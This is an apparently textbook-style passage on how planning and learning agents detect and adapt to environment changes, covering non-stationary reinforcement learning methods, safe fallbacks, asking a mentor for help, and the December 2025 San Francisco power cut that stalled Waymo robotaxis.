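Repairing a plan isn't always faster than replanning from scratch. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, repair is no easier, and that keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder. Repair can also preserve an approach that no longer makes sense. If the key to the door hangs in an office ten steps away, the robot could keep its original route by fetching the key, but this would take at least 23 steps from the door, compared with 15 for the detour.

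Neither method helps if the model still treats the door as unlocked. FF-Replan, a program that won a 2004 probabilistic planning competition, assumed a single outcome for each action and replanned whenever something else happened. At a locked door, it would keep producing the same plan, as PLANEX would. The robot has to record the failures, or mark the door as locked, before it replans.

For the door robot, repair and replanning lead to the same detour, so choosing between them matters less than deciding at the start of the trip whether to try the door. Three failed tries followed by the detour take $3+3+15=21$ steps, 9 more than taking the detour from the start. On a normal day, trying the door first takes 6.12 steps on average, 5.88 fewer than the detour. Trying the door first therefore takes fewer steps on average unless the door is locked on more than about 40% of trips.

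| Tries before turning round | Trip if the door is locked | Average trip on a normal day | Door first pays unless it is locked on more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 7.30 | 40% of trips |
| 2 | 20 | 6.23 | 42% |
| 3 | 21 | 6.12 | 40% |
| 5 | 23 | 6.11 | 35% |

The robot should choose its route by the chance that the door is locked on this trip, given what happened on the last one. A door that is locked on 10% of days is normally worth trying. If it was locked yesterday and the caretaker unlocks it on only one day in ten, the chance that it is still locked is 90%, and the robot should take the detour.

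### Windows, discounts and restarts

After a change, a learner has to adjust how its estimates use past data, because it has no list of steps to repair. A sliding window keeps only the most recent observations. Discounting keeps them all but gives each less weight as it ages. A restart discards all past observations at once.

The table below compares the first two methods for estimating the door's success rate. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate while the door is normal. The last column gives the number of failures at a locked door before the estimate falls below 1/13, when turning round becomes the better choice.

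| Estimate based on | Typical error | Failures before turning round looks better |
|---|---|---|
| The last 39 tries | 0.048 | 36 |
| All tries, with a weight of 5% on each new one | 0.048 | 48 |
| The last 1,000 tries | 0.009 | 915 |

When both methods have the same typical error, the window recovers from an abrupt change sooner than discounting, because old successes drop out completely instead of fading. Discounting needs less memory, since the program stores only the current estimate. Both are slow here compared with a detector, which can signal a change after three or four tries.

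Restarting on a fixed schedule discards good data when nothing has changed. Wei and Luo (2021) point out in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that fixed windows, fixed discounts and scheduled restarts fall short of the best possible regret when changes are rare, even if the designer knows how many changes there will be.

Nonaka and colleagues tried to make restarts less wasteful. They started from RestartQ-UCB, the algorithm by Mao and colleagues whose regret bound illustrated variation budgets. At each restart, the algorithm resets the value of every action to the highest total reward possible, so the learner tries them all again. With 20 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, that value is 20 at the first step.

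A partial restart raises each learned value only as much as the variation budget allows. Optimal values can differ between two episodes by at most the reward budget plus half the transition budget times the largest later value. If the rewards don't change, the transition budget is 0.6 and no later value exceeds 10, the difference is at most 3. An action with a learned value of 2 then restarts at 5 instead of 20, so the learner spends less time finding out that the action is poor.

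An adaptive restart treats relearning as an investment. The program measures how many episodes the learner needed to settle down at the beginning and uses that number as its window. Let $r_L$ be the reward it earned in that first window, $r_B$ the best reward in any window so far, $r_C$ the reward in the latest one, and $N$ the number of windows left in the run. The program restarts if

$$N r_C < r_L+(N-1)\,r_B .$$

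With $r_L=40$, $r_B=100$ and $r_C=60$, restarting yields more total reward if more than one and a half windows remain. Near the end of a run, the learner gets more reward by keeping a mediocre policy.

Together, partial and adaptive restarts reduced dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a combination-lock environment with abrupt changes. In the lock environment, a third version that raises only the values along affected paths reduced regret by 91%, with a different base learner. These figures come from five trials in each of the two kinds of environment. As Nonaka and colleagues note, the adaptive rule does not detect changes that leave the agent's reward the same, so if a robot using it were taking the detour, unlocking the door would not trigger a restart.

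### Data from a building that never existed

Recent data can mislead a learner even when every observation is correct. Cheung and colleagues demonstrate this with two states and two actions, which one can picture as two rooms joined by a red door and a blue door. One door is always open and the other locked, so the robot can always cross in one step. Over 1,000 steps, the caretaker swaps the doors every 250 steps, and the robot has bad luck with its choices:

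| Steps | Open door | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | Blue | Tries the red door from room 1 and fails 250 times |
| 251–500 | Red | Crosses by the red door, then tries the blue one from room 2 and fails 249 times |
| 501–750 | Blue | Tries the red door from room 2 and fails 250 times |
| 751–1,000 | Red | Crosses by the red door, then tries the blue one from room 1 and fails 249 times |

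From either room, the red door has opened once in 251 tries and the blue door never in 249. A model based on these data predicts that crossing takes 251 steps on average. The two doors were never locked at the same time, but nearly all the data on each door come from periods when it was locked. The model therefore describes a building with both doors padlocked at once. With a rectangular ambiguity set, a robust planner must also consider such a building.

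If room 2 offers a better reward, a robot planning with this model will have little reason to go there. Learners usually overcome such errors through optimism, which means planning with the most favourable transition function within their error margins, but those margins shrink as data accumulate. Cheung and colleagues prove that, for a window of $W$ steps, crossing takes time of order $\sqrt{W/\log W}$ even under the most favourable function within the margins. Slot machines don't cause this problem, because a wrong estimate of one machine's average payoff doesn't make any other machine seem unreachable.

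The remedy is to widen the margins by a fixed amount $\eta$, so that the learner considers every transition function $p$ with

$$\big\lVert p(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1\le \text{(sampling margin)}+\eta .$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the learner can move five percentage points of probability from "stays put" to "crosses", however many failures the robot has recorded. In the most favourable case, crossing then takes at most 20 steps on average. That estimate is still pessimistic, but it may be low enough to make the robot try.

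The proof that widening works has two cases. If the current transition function lies within the widened margins, the optimistic plan is reasonable. If it lies outside them, the transitions must have changed by more than $\eta$ within the window, and the variation budget limits how often that can happen. In a run of a million steps with only these three swaps, the budget is 6, and the recommended settings are a window of about 2,500 steps and an $\eta$ of about 0.13.

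Widening also has a drawback, because the learner keeps treating closed crossings as open. The regret bound contains a term proportional to $\eta$ times the number of steps, so an $\eta$ of 0.13 allows a loss of about 0.13 per step even in a building where every room is one step from every other. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can do without widening if, for each pair of states, some action leads from one to the other with at least a fixed probability throughout the run. In the two rooms, a third door that opened half the time throughout the run would satisfy this condition. They show that the condition also holds for a shop that reorders a single product, under a mild assumption about demand.

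### MASTER and the missing budget

The best window length and $\eta$ depend on how much the environment will change, which the designer rarely knows. Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, does not require this information because it runs copies of an ordinary learner for different lengths of time.

The program divides a run into blocks, each twice as long as the last. In a block of 1,024 trips, one copy of the learner is available throughout, and shorter copies start at random moments. If the learner's average loss falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trips, about 8 copies will last 16 trips and about 32 will last one trip. The shortest available copy chooses the action, and the longer ones pause until it has finished.

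Short-lived copies of the learner can discover improvements that a settled copy would miss. Suppose the main copy has learned to take the detour, and the caretaker then unlocks the door. The main copy hardly ever tries the door again, but a new copy starts with no information about the building, so it tries every route. If the new copy runs for long enough, it will find the unlocked door and earn much more reward than the main copy did.

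MASTER restarts everything when either of two tests fails. Each copy of the learner gives an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, which should not be too low while the environment stays the same. One test fails if a copy earns clearly more than the lowest estimate in the block, which suggests that something has improved. The other fails if rewards since the start of the block are clearly below the estimates, which suggests that something has got worse. Both tests use the learner's performance guarantee as their standard, so MASTER doesn't need a variation budget.

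In practice, the tests are far too cautious. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculate that the test for improvements requires a difference of at least

$$\frac{54\,(\log_2T+1)\,\ln T}{\sqrt T}$$

in a run of $T$ steps. For a million steps this is 15.6, although the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and can't differ by more than 1. Both tests can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, and for the simplest slot-machine problem the minimum is 143 billion. In shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like a learner that restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds the largest possible loss until the run reaches about $4\times10^{14}$ steps.

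The guarantee is in dispute even for longer runs. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis and colleagues report an error in how the proof handles the random scheduling of copies. A failed test ends a block early, and whether a test fails depends partly on which copies have run. Knowing that a block is still running therefore changes the probability that a particular copy was scheduled, but the proof treats this probability as fixed. An independent check would be useful because they have a competing method, though the error they describe is specific.

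MASTER is also less suited to the door robot than to problems with fixed-length trips. *Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) applies it to problems where each trip lasts until the agent reaches a goal. This required changing one of MASTER's tests, and the regret was still higher than optimal.

### What DARLING adds for abrupt changes

MASTER looks for changes indirectly, by checking whether the learner earns as much reward as it should. DARLING tests the rewards and transitions directly, using its episodes of random actions. It keeps a separate record for each combination of state, action and step, and runs a statistical test on each record to check for a shift in the average. When any test signals a shift, DARLING resets the learner and clears the records.

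The designer can combine DARLING with any learner that works well in a stationary environment. If the learner is suitable, DARLING's dynamic regret matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound that Gerogiannis and colleagues prove for abrupt changes. DARLING does not need the number of changes in advance to achieve this.

This guarantee requires reachable states and well-separated changes. These conditions are hard to meet because DARLING needs enough data on every combination of state, action and step. Suppose a building has 54 cells and four actions, and the robot makes 50,000 trips of 20 steps. Before the first restart, DARLING's formula sets aside about one trip in 800 for random actions, or 63 trips and 1,260 actions in total. There are 4,320 combinations of cell, action and step, so most would have no data.

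The door would be among the hardest places to test. A robot that chooses among four actions at random has a 1 in 64 chance of walking straight to the door and a 1 in 4 chance of then trying it. If one trip in 800 is random, the robot does both about once in 200,000 trips. A designer who suspects the door has changed would do far better to send the robot there on purpose.

DARLING nevertheless did well in experiments that violated its conditions. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 episodes in ten environments, with up to 659 abrupt changes on average or with gradual drift. It collected more reward than the competing methods in all the tests with abrupt changes, and it also did well under drift. These results are good evidence for the method in small simulated environments, but the theorem doesn't explain them, so it is hard to predict where the method would fail.

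A full restart also discards what the learner knows about corridors that haven't changed. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli defend restarts by citing theoretical work by Peng and Papadimitriou (2024), which holds that in the worst case, starting again is often no more complex than adapting. This argument is weaker when the only change is one locked door in a familiar building, because that is far from the worst case.

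### Changing one rule instead of everything

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents WorldCloner, which combines a neural policy with a world model made of rules. Each rule consists of the situations in which it applies, an action and the action's effect. For example, one rule might be that using the yellow key in front of the locked door unlocks it. The situations are described as ranges, such as all positions from column 2 to column 5.

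When the agent observes a transition, the program compares it with the rules:

1. If a rule already predicts it, nothing changes.
2. If a rule has the right action and effect but doesn't cover the situation, the program extends the rule's range.
3. If a rule covers the situation but predicts the wrong effect, the program splits its range and removes the part that failed.
4. If no rule fits, the program writes a new one for exactly this situation.

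One observation is enough to correct a rule without changing the rest of the model. The LoCA experiments showed that neural world models have trouble making this kind of local correction.

After the initial training, WorldCloner stops learning and uses its rules to detect changes. It signals a change when observations violate the same rule twice in a row, or when predictions keep failing in the same state. It then corrects the rules and retrains the policy on a mixture of 60% real experience and 40% imagined experience generated from the corrected rules.

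Balloch and colleagues tested WorldCloner in 8-by-8 gridworlds against DreamerV2 and PPO, a widely used model-free method. Both of these kept learning throughout. In one test, the door began to require a different key. In another, harmless lava became deadly, closing a short route. In the third, deadly lava became harmless, opening one. The table gives the average number of real steps, over three runs, that each program took to reach 95% of its final performance.

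| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| The lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| The lava becomes safe | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |

DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the new key, but it needed 382 million policy updates, compared with 1.63 million for WorldCloner. The better program depends on whether real steps or computing time is scarcer.

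DreamerV2 did not find the newly safe shortcut through the lava in 2.5 million further steps. Its policy learns only from imagined experience, and its world model still predicted that the lava was deadly. The old route still led to the goal, so the policy kept using it and the model received no new data about the lava. The other two programs found the shortcut because their policies still varied a little, but they took more than 25,000 steps to react. WorldCloner's detector can't help here, because the agent would have to enter the lava to violate the rule about it.

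The results also suggest that correcting the model is easier than adapting the policy. WorldCloner can correct a rule after one observation, but its policy needed 980,000 steps to adapt to a new key in a grid of 64 cells. A planner that searched the corrected rules directly could have stopped trying the yellow key immediately, though it would still have had to discover that the blue one worked.

All these gridworlds are deterministic, and the program receives the type, colour and position of every object. The rules can represent several possible effects, but an alarm triggered by two violations would go off about once every 110 tries at a normal door.

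### Searching with an outdated policy or model

An agent may have a correct new model long before it has a policy to match. Monte Carlo tree search can bridge the gap. It simulates many possible continuations from the current state and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. With little time, though, its estimates are poor. Pettet and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, therefore combine the search with the old policy's values in a method called PA-MCTS. The agent chooses the action with the highest

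$$\alpha\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{search}}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ comes from training before the change, and $G_{\text{search}}$ comes from a search with an up-to-date model.

Suppose the robot is standing at the locked door and its new model includes the lock. The search gives a value of −15 for a step back and −16 for another try, which would waste one step before the detour. The old values are −3.11 for another try and −5.11 for a step back, after which the old policy would return to the door. If $\alpha$ is greater than 1/3, another try has the higher combined value, so the robot will keep trying forever even though its model includes the lock.

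After a small change, the old values are more useful. If the success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8, the old value of trying the door is wrong by only 0.14 steps, which may well be less than the error of a hurried search. Pettet and colleagues prove that the combined score picks the best action under certain conditions, and in their experiments PA-MCTS did better than the alternatives when computation time was short. The designer still has to match $\alpha$ to the size of the change, and the method assumes that the new model is already known.

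*Act as You Learn* (Luo et al., 2024) presents ADA-MCTS, which learns the new model while it acts. It distinguishes randomness in the environment from uncertainty due to a lack of recent data. It assumes bad outcomes where recent data are scarce, much like the worst-case search of Lecarpentier and Rachelson, and plans normally where it has gathered enough. For the door robot, three failed tries make the model of the door more reliable but leave the detour as uncertain as before. The robot would therefore be careful on the detour at first, which is sensible if the event that closed the door, such as a fire alarm, may have affected the detour too.

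### Keeping limits during adaptation

An agent that is safe before a change and after adapting to it can still break its safety limits while it adapts. The usual formal model of such limits is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a limit. Most methods for solving constrained MDPs assume a stationary environment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) addresses the harder problem of satisfying the constraints while the agent adapts.

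Suppose a trip is late if it takes more than 20 steps, and at most 5% of the robot's trips may be late. A robot that tries the door up to five times is late on one normal trip in 100,000. When the door is locked, the trip takes 23 steps, so the robot is late until it changes its model and switches to the detour. If that takes three trips and the caretaker starts a long lock once in every 100 trips, the robot is late on 3% of trips, which is within the limit. With a lock once in every 50 trips, it is late on 6% and exceeds the limit, even though its old policy is punctual on normal trips and its new one is punctual during a lock.

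The number of violations during each adaptation therefore matters as much as the quality of the final policy. Faster learning would reduce that number, but restricting what the robot may do while it learns can prevent violations altogether. With the two-try policy, the robot meets the 20-step deadline however slowly it learns, as long as the detour stays open. A restriction that depends on a model may fail to prevent violations when the model is outdated.

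### Deciding that the agent is ready again

A rising reward curve doesn't prove that an agent has recovered, because the agent may have done well by luck or only on easy trips. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) treats certifying that the agent is ready as a separate task after diagnosis and recovery. For the door robot, the amount of evidence needed depends mostly on what the designer wants to certify.

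After $n$ successes in a row, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. Two successes give a lower limit of 0.22, which is above 1/7, so they are enough to certify that the door is again the better route. Certifying that the door works as well as before, with a success rate of at least 0.9, takes 29 in a row, and a door that does work as well as before would fail that test 95 times in 100. It therefore makes more sense to certify that the robot will choose the right route than to require the door's original success rate.

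A certificate is weaker if the agent can retake the test until it passes. An agent that isn't ready but has a 5% chance of passing each time has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. The designer should fix the number of attempts in advance or set a stricter standard for each one.

The test should also include skills that the change didn't affect. In Nijjer's experiments, an agent kept an accurate world model but lost the ability to act on it, which shows how a recovery can damage old skills. A robot that has just relearned the door should walk the detour once before it returns to service, unless recent trips have shown that it can.

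### Forgetting and remembering

Most of these methods assume that old data are useless after a change. That is reasonable when a motor wears out, but if a caretaker locks the door every winter, data from earlier winters become useful again. In the walker experiments of Yang and colleagues, discarding old data helped when the motors permanently lost half their strength and hurt when their strength alternated.

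An agent can prepare for conditions that may return by storing a model of each. RL-CD, a 2006 method that Nonaka and colleagues describe, keeps several partial models and compares how well they predict recent events. When conditions change, it selects the most suitable model, and builds new ones as needed. Unlike the hidden-mode model of Choi and colleagues, it doesn't require the number of modes to be set in advance.

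Suppose the door alternates between open and locked, staying in each state for 50 trips on average, and the robot has stored a model of each state. If it used the door successfully yesterday, there is a 1 in 50 chance that the door is locked today. After three failed tries the probability rises to 95%, so the robot turns round and takes the detour from the next trip on. It takes 9 extra steps because of the lock. A robot that changes its model only after failures on three separate trips takes 27, so the stored model saves 18 steps each time the caretaker locks the door.

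If only a trolley was blocking the door, a robot that switches at once will take the detour until its next scheduled check, about 11 trips later, and waste roughly 60 steps. Switching at once therefore saves steps on average only if real locks are more than three times as common as trolleys that block three tries in a row. The robot can reduce the expected waste by checking the door again on the next trip, which adds 7 steps if the door is locked and saves most of the 60 if it isn't.

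The robot can forget last summer's tries when it acts, by leaving them out of its current estimate, and still keep them on disk. They do no harm there unless it mistakes the present conditions for the old ones. A stored model can also become outdated while it is not in use. If the door comes back into service after 40 weeks and the stiffening hinge has kept lowering the success rate by 0.01 a week, the true rate is 0.5, but the stored model still gives 0.9. That model is good enough for choosing the route, since the door route takes 7 steps on average and the detour takes 12. But a detector that signals at three net failures would now give an alarm about every 12 tries, so the robot should re-estimate the success rate before it relies on the detector again.

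## Stopping safely and asking for help

Replanning and relearning keep a robot moving while it finds out what has changed. Continuing to move is usually right if a mistake wastes only a few steps. If a mistake could strand the robot permanently, it may be better to stop acting on the model and use a fallback, a simple behaviour such as halting or asking a person for help.

### When to stop acting on the model

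A robot has the strongest reason to use a fallback when it can't undo its next step, its detector has signalled a change, and it doesn't know the cause. If the step is reversible, the robot can try it. If the detector hasn't signalled a change, the model's probabilities are still the best guide available. If the robot knows the cause, it can correct the model and replan.

Suppose the robot is about to go through a door that latches behind it. It loses 94 if it gets trapped, as before, and 10 if it waits for a person, so it should ask for help if the chance of getting trapped is above 10/94, or about 11%. On a normal day the chance may be 1%, so the robot goes ahead. But suppose it has just found another door shut for no known reason, and half of all such surprises also block the corridor beyond the latching door. The chance is then 50%, so the robot should ask. If the building's calendar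 shows that the caretaker is only repairing the shut door's lock, the chance falls back to 1%.

The threshold for asking depends on the fallback as much as on the danger. If the caretaker has gone home and waiting means a loss of 60, the robot should ask only if the chance of getting trapped is above 64%. So a designer has to estimate the consequences of the fallback as carefully as those of the plan.

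### Standing still is also an action

Stopping has consequences. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot that stops in a narrow corridor blocks everyone behind it. A fallback such as stopping has preconditions and effects like any other action, so it belongs in the designer's table of assumptions.

| Fallback | What must be true | What can go wrong meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Nobody needs the spot where the robot stands | The battery runs down; people queue behind the robot |
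| Go to a waiting place and stop | The way there still works | The robot acts on a doubtful model for a few more steps |
| Ask and wait | Somebody answers in time | The answer is out of date when it arrives |
| Take a default route | The default route is open | The event that closed the first route has closed this one too |

Plans for stopping safely can easily overlook the battery. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo driverless taxis ran out of power while idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and then blocked traffic for hours. A stopped car can move aside later if its battery still has charge, but otherwise it needs a tow truck.

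A good fallback relies on fewer assumptions than the plan it replaces, and above all does not rely on whatever has just failed. For the door robot, the best choice is often to go back a few cells to a wide part of the corridor, because it crossed those cells moments ago and its information about them is recent. It can't go back once a door has latched behind it, which is another reason to stop before an irreversible step rather than after it.

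### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A robot that asks before every step is little use, while one that never asks may eventually make an irreparable mistake. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that needs to ask less and less often. The agent starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. At every step it does the following:

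1. It takes the most probable worlds until together they hold more than a fixed share $\beta$ of the total probability.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value across these worlds, which is called the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world at random from its beliefs, and one guess about how the mentor behaves, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

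This is robust planning with an ambiguity set that comes from the agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot assigns 97% probability to a clear corridor and 3% to a blocked one. It ignores the possibility of a blocked corridor when $\beta=0.95$ but plans for it when $\beta=0.99$.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Their safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event that has never happened before, provided the event is within a chosen limit of computational complexity. This holds even if no designer thought of the event.

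The proof pairs the true world $\mu$ with an imaginary twin $\mu_E$. The twin is identical until $E$ happens, after which all rewards are zero forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio $c_E$ between their probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the agent's set, and any plan that leads directly to $E$ has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan, or asks the mentor if every plan has a value of zero. With $w(\mu)$ as the prior probability of the true world, this protection lasts for the agent's whole life with a probability of at least

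$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

If the true world has a prior probability of 1% and its twin is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.9999999$. If the mentor chooses every action for a period and this raises the probability of the true world to 50%, the agent can leave out fifty times as much probability and keep the same guarantee.

The argument also applies to surprises from outside. Suppose a fire door shuts for the first time, and let $E$ be "acting while that door is shut". Every action brings about $E$, so the pessimistic value is zero and the agent asks the mentor for help. Once the mentor acts and the agent still receives some reward, this rules out the twin, and the agent no longer needs to ask because of the door.

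The guarantee requires the true world to be on the agent's list. If the list is as broad as AIXI's, this assumption is mild, but the agent is impractical. Cohen and Hutter accept this and offer the agent as a model for practical approximations. Their performance results hold only in the limit, so the results don't show how many questions the agent will ask in its first year.

The mentor doesn't have to be skilled, but the designer must trust the mentor not to cause the catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter distinguish this from trusting a person to recognise a dangerous plan. A caretaker who would never walk into a flooded basement might still approve a robot's route that leads there. In their design, the mentor therefore chooses the action instead of approving the agent's choice.

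### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent has no list of possible worlds. In each round, it observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of all the payoffs. If the chance is 99.9% in each round, it is only about 37% over 1,000 rounds. The agent never observes these chances and learns only what the mentor would do.

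Regret here is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The total regret has to approach zero, not just the average, because small risks add up.

In general, no agent can achieve this with few questions. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The wrong action adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is then at most about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

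The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. The mentor's advice must also carry over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. Using the mentor's answer for a similar situation $x'$ may therefore add a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

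The algorithm gives more weight to policies that match the mentor's past answers. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds to update these weights, and in other rounds it picks a policy according to them. Before taking that policy's action, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a nearby situation. If not, it queries the mentor.

Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question approach zero, but the rate depends heavily on $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million rounds are:

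| Features | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

So "few" describes the long run, and a robot with a camera would need a very compact description of what it sees.

Local generalization is also a strong assumption when the world changes. Suppose a familiar door gets a new handle that makes it latch, and the robot's description of the situation leaves out the handle. The situation then looks identical to one in which the mentor said "go through", so the distance between them is zero and the robot doesn't ask. A designer can reduce this problem by adding the change detector's output to the description. After an alarm, even a familiar door would then count as unfamiliar.

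In this model's comparison between the agent and the mentor, the agent's actions don't determine which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to MDPs in which some steps are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. With its algorithm, regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps.

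All these guarantees assume that the helper follows a fixed policy and answers every question immediately, so they don't cover a tired or hurried person whose answers get worse during the day. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues add that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists.

The theory also assumes one agent per mentor, so each mentor gets at most one question per step. A thousand agents sharing a helpdesk can ask a thousand questions in one step, and an event that is new to one agent is often new to all of them.

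### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's system already modelled dark traffic lights. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published after the outage, Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car may also ask a person to confirm its choice. Waymo had introduced these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

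That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, or roughly one for every four or five dark signals crossed. City officials took the number of stops from Waymo's data. Some accounts report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but there were only about 1,000 in the city, so that figure is probably a count of stops.

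More than 60 Waymo cars had to wait for someone to move them manually. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted at least 63. Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks, with first responders moving a car in two instances, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

According to SFCTA, the stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires. One was the substation fire, so the cars obstructed work on the fault that had made them stop.

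The city also had trouble reaching a person at Waymo. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on the company's line for first responders. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a later investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives a total of 31 calls and almost three hours on the line. It also gives the same figures of almost 1,600 stops and about 60 cars moved by hand. Axios reports that mobile networks, which requests for help also depend on, failed too.

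Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprinted newspaper report, describes the evening. At 4 p.m., Waymo said its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted the company's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck. Waymo paused service at 6 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday evening, according to Fortune (2025).

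Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. At a public hearing in March 2026, its representatives also described better staffing for surges and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to SFCTA, they declined to disclose how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators Waymo had per car, though KQED reports a company figure of 70 operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Land Use and Transportation Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026) record only that the committee heard and filed the matter. Since July 2026, a state law has required a human to answer first responders within 30 seconds.

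### When every car asks at once

Such a system can work well for years and then fail within an hour. Suppose 20 helpers look after 1,000 cars and each take a minute per request, so together they can handle 1,200 requests an hour. On a normal day, 400 requests arrive each hour, and hardly any car waits.

In a power cut, 1,800 requests arrive each hour, and the queue grows by 600 an hour. After two hours, 1,200 cars or repeat requests are waiting, and a new request takes an hour to reach a helper. If requests then drop back to 400 an hour, the helpers still need another hour and a half to clear the queue. If the power cut also makes each request take two minutes, the queue grows twice as fast. Stopped cars make this worse by holding up other cars, which may then ask for help too.

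The helpdesk would have looked very safe if cars were assumed to ask for help independently of each other. Under that assumption, the number of requests per hour has a standard deviation of only about 20 around its average of 400. A load of 1,200 would be 40 standard deviations above the average, which should never happen. The fallback relied on this assumption, which fails in a power cut because every car meets the same surprise at once.

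Hiring ten more helpers would keep the queue from growing when 1,800 requests arrive an hour, but they would have little to do on normal days. Avoiding repeated questions would cost less. If the cars face 300 dark intersections, a helper could confirm each one once an hour and share the answer with every car that passes, which would take 300 answers an hour instead of 1,800. However, one wrong or outdated answer would then affect many cars. For example, police officers directed traffic at some intersections during the San Francisco outage, and a shared answer to treat one of those as a four-way stop would be wrong because cars there should follow the officer.

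The company can also take cars off the road early. At 1.8 requests per car each hour, 20 helpers can support 667 cars, so the queue stops growing once a third of the fleet has parked. Finally, each car needs a deadline for receiving an answer and a default action if none arrives, like the door robot that waits five steps and then takes the detour. The car could pull over before the intersection if there is room.

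Waymo's outage data address one cause of mass requests, but the next problems had others. Floods followed the July gridlock. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes cars that stopped in flooded streets in November 2026. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, so its cars have both stopped too late and stopped in the wrong place.

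According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get stuck at once, whatever stops them. But it only works with a forecast, and a substation fire comes without warning, so the cars on the road still need a safe place to wait when nobody answers their requests for help.

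## Testing agents with hidden changes, and how language-model agents do

Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in small power cuts, and only a large one revealed that they could leave cars standing all over a city. A designer can look for such weaknesses before deployment by changing something in a test environment without telling the agent.

### How to run the test

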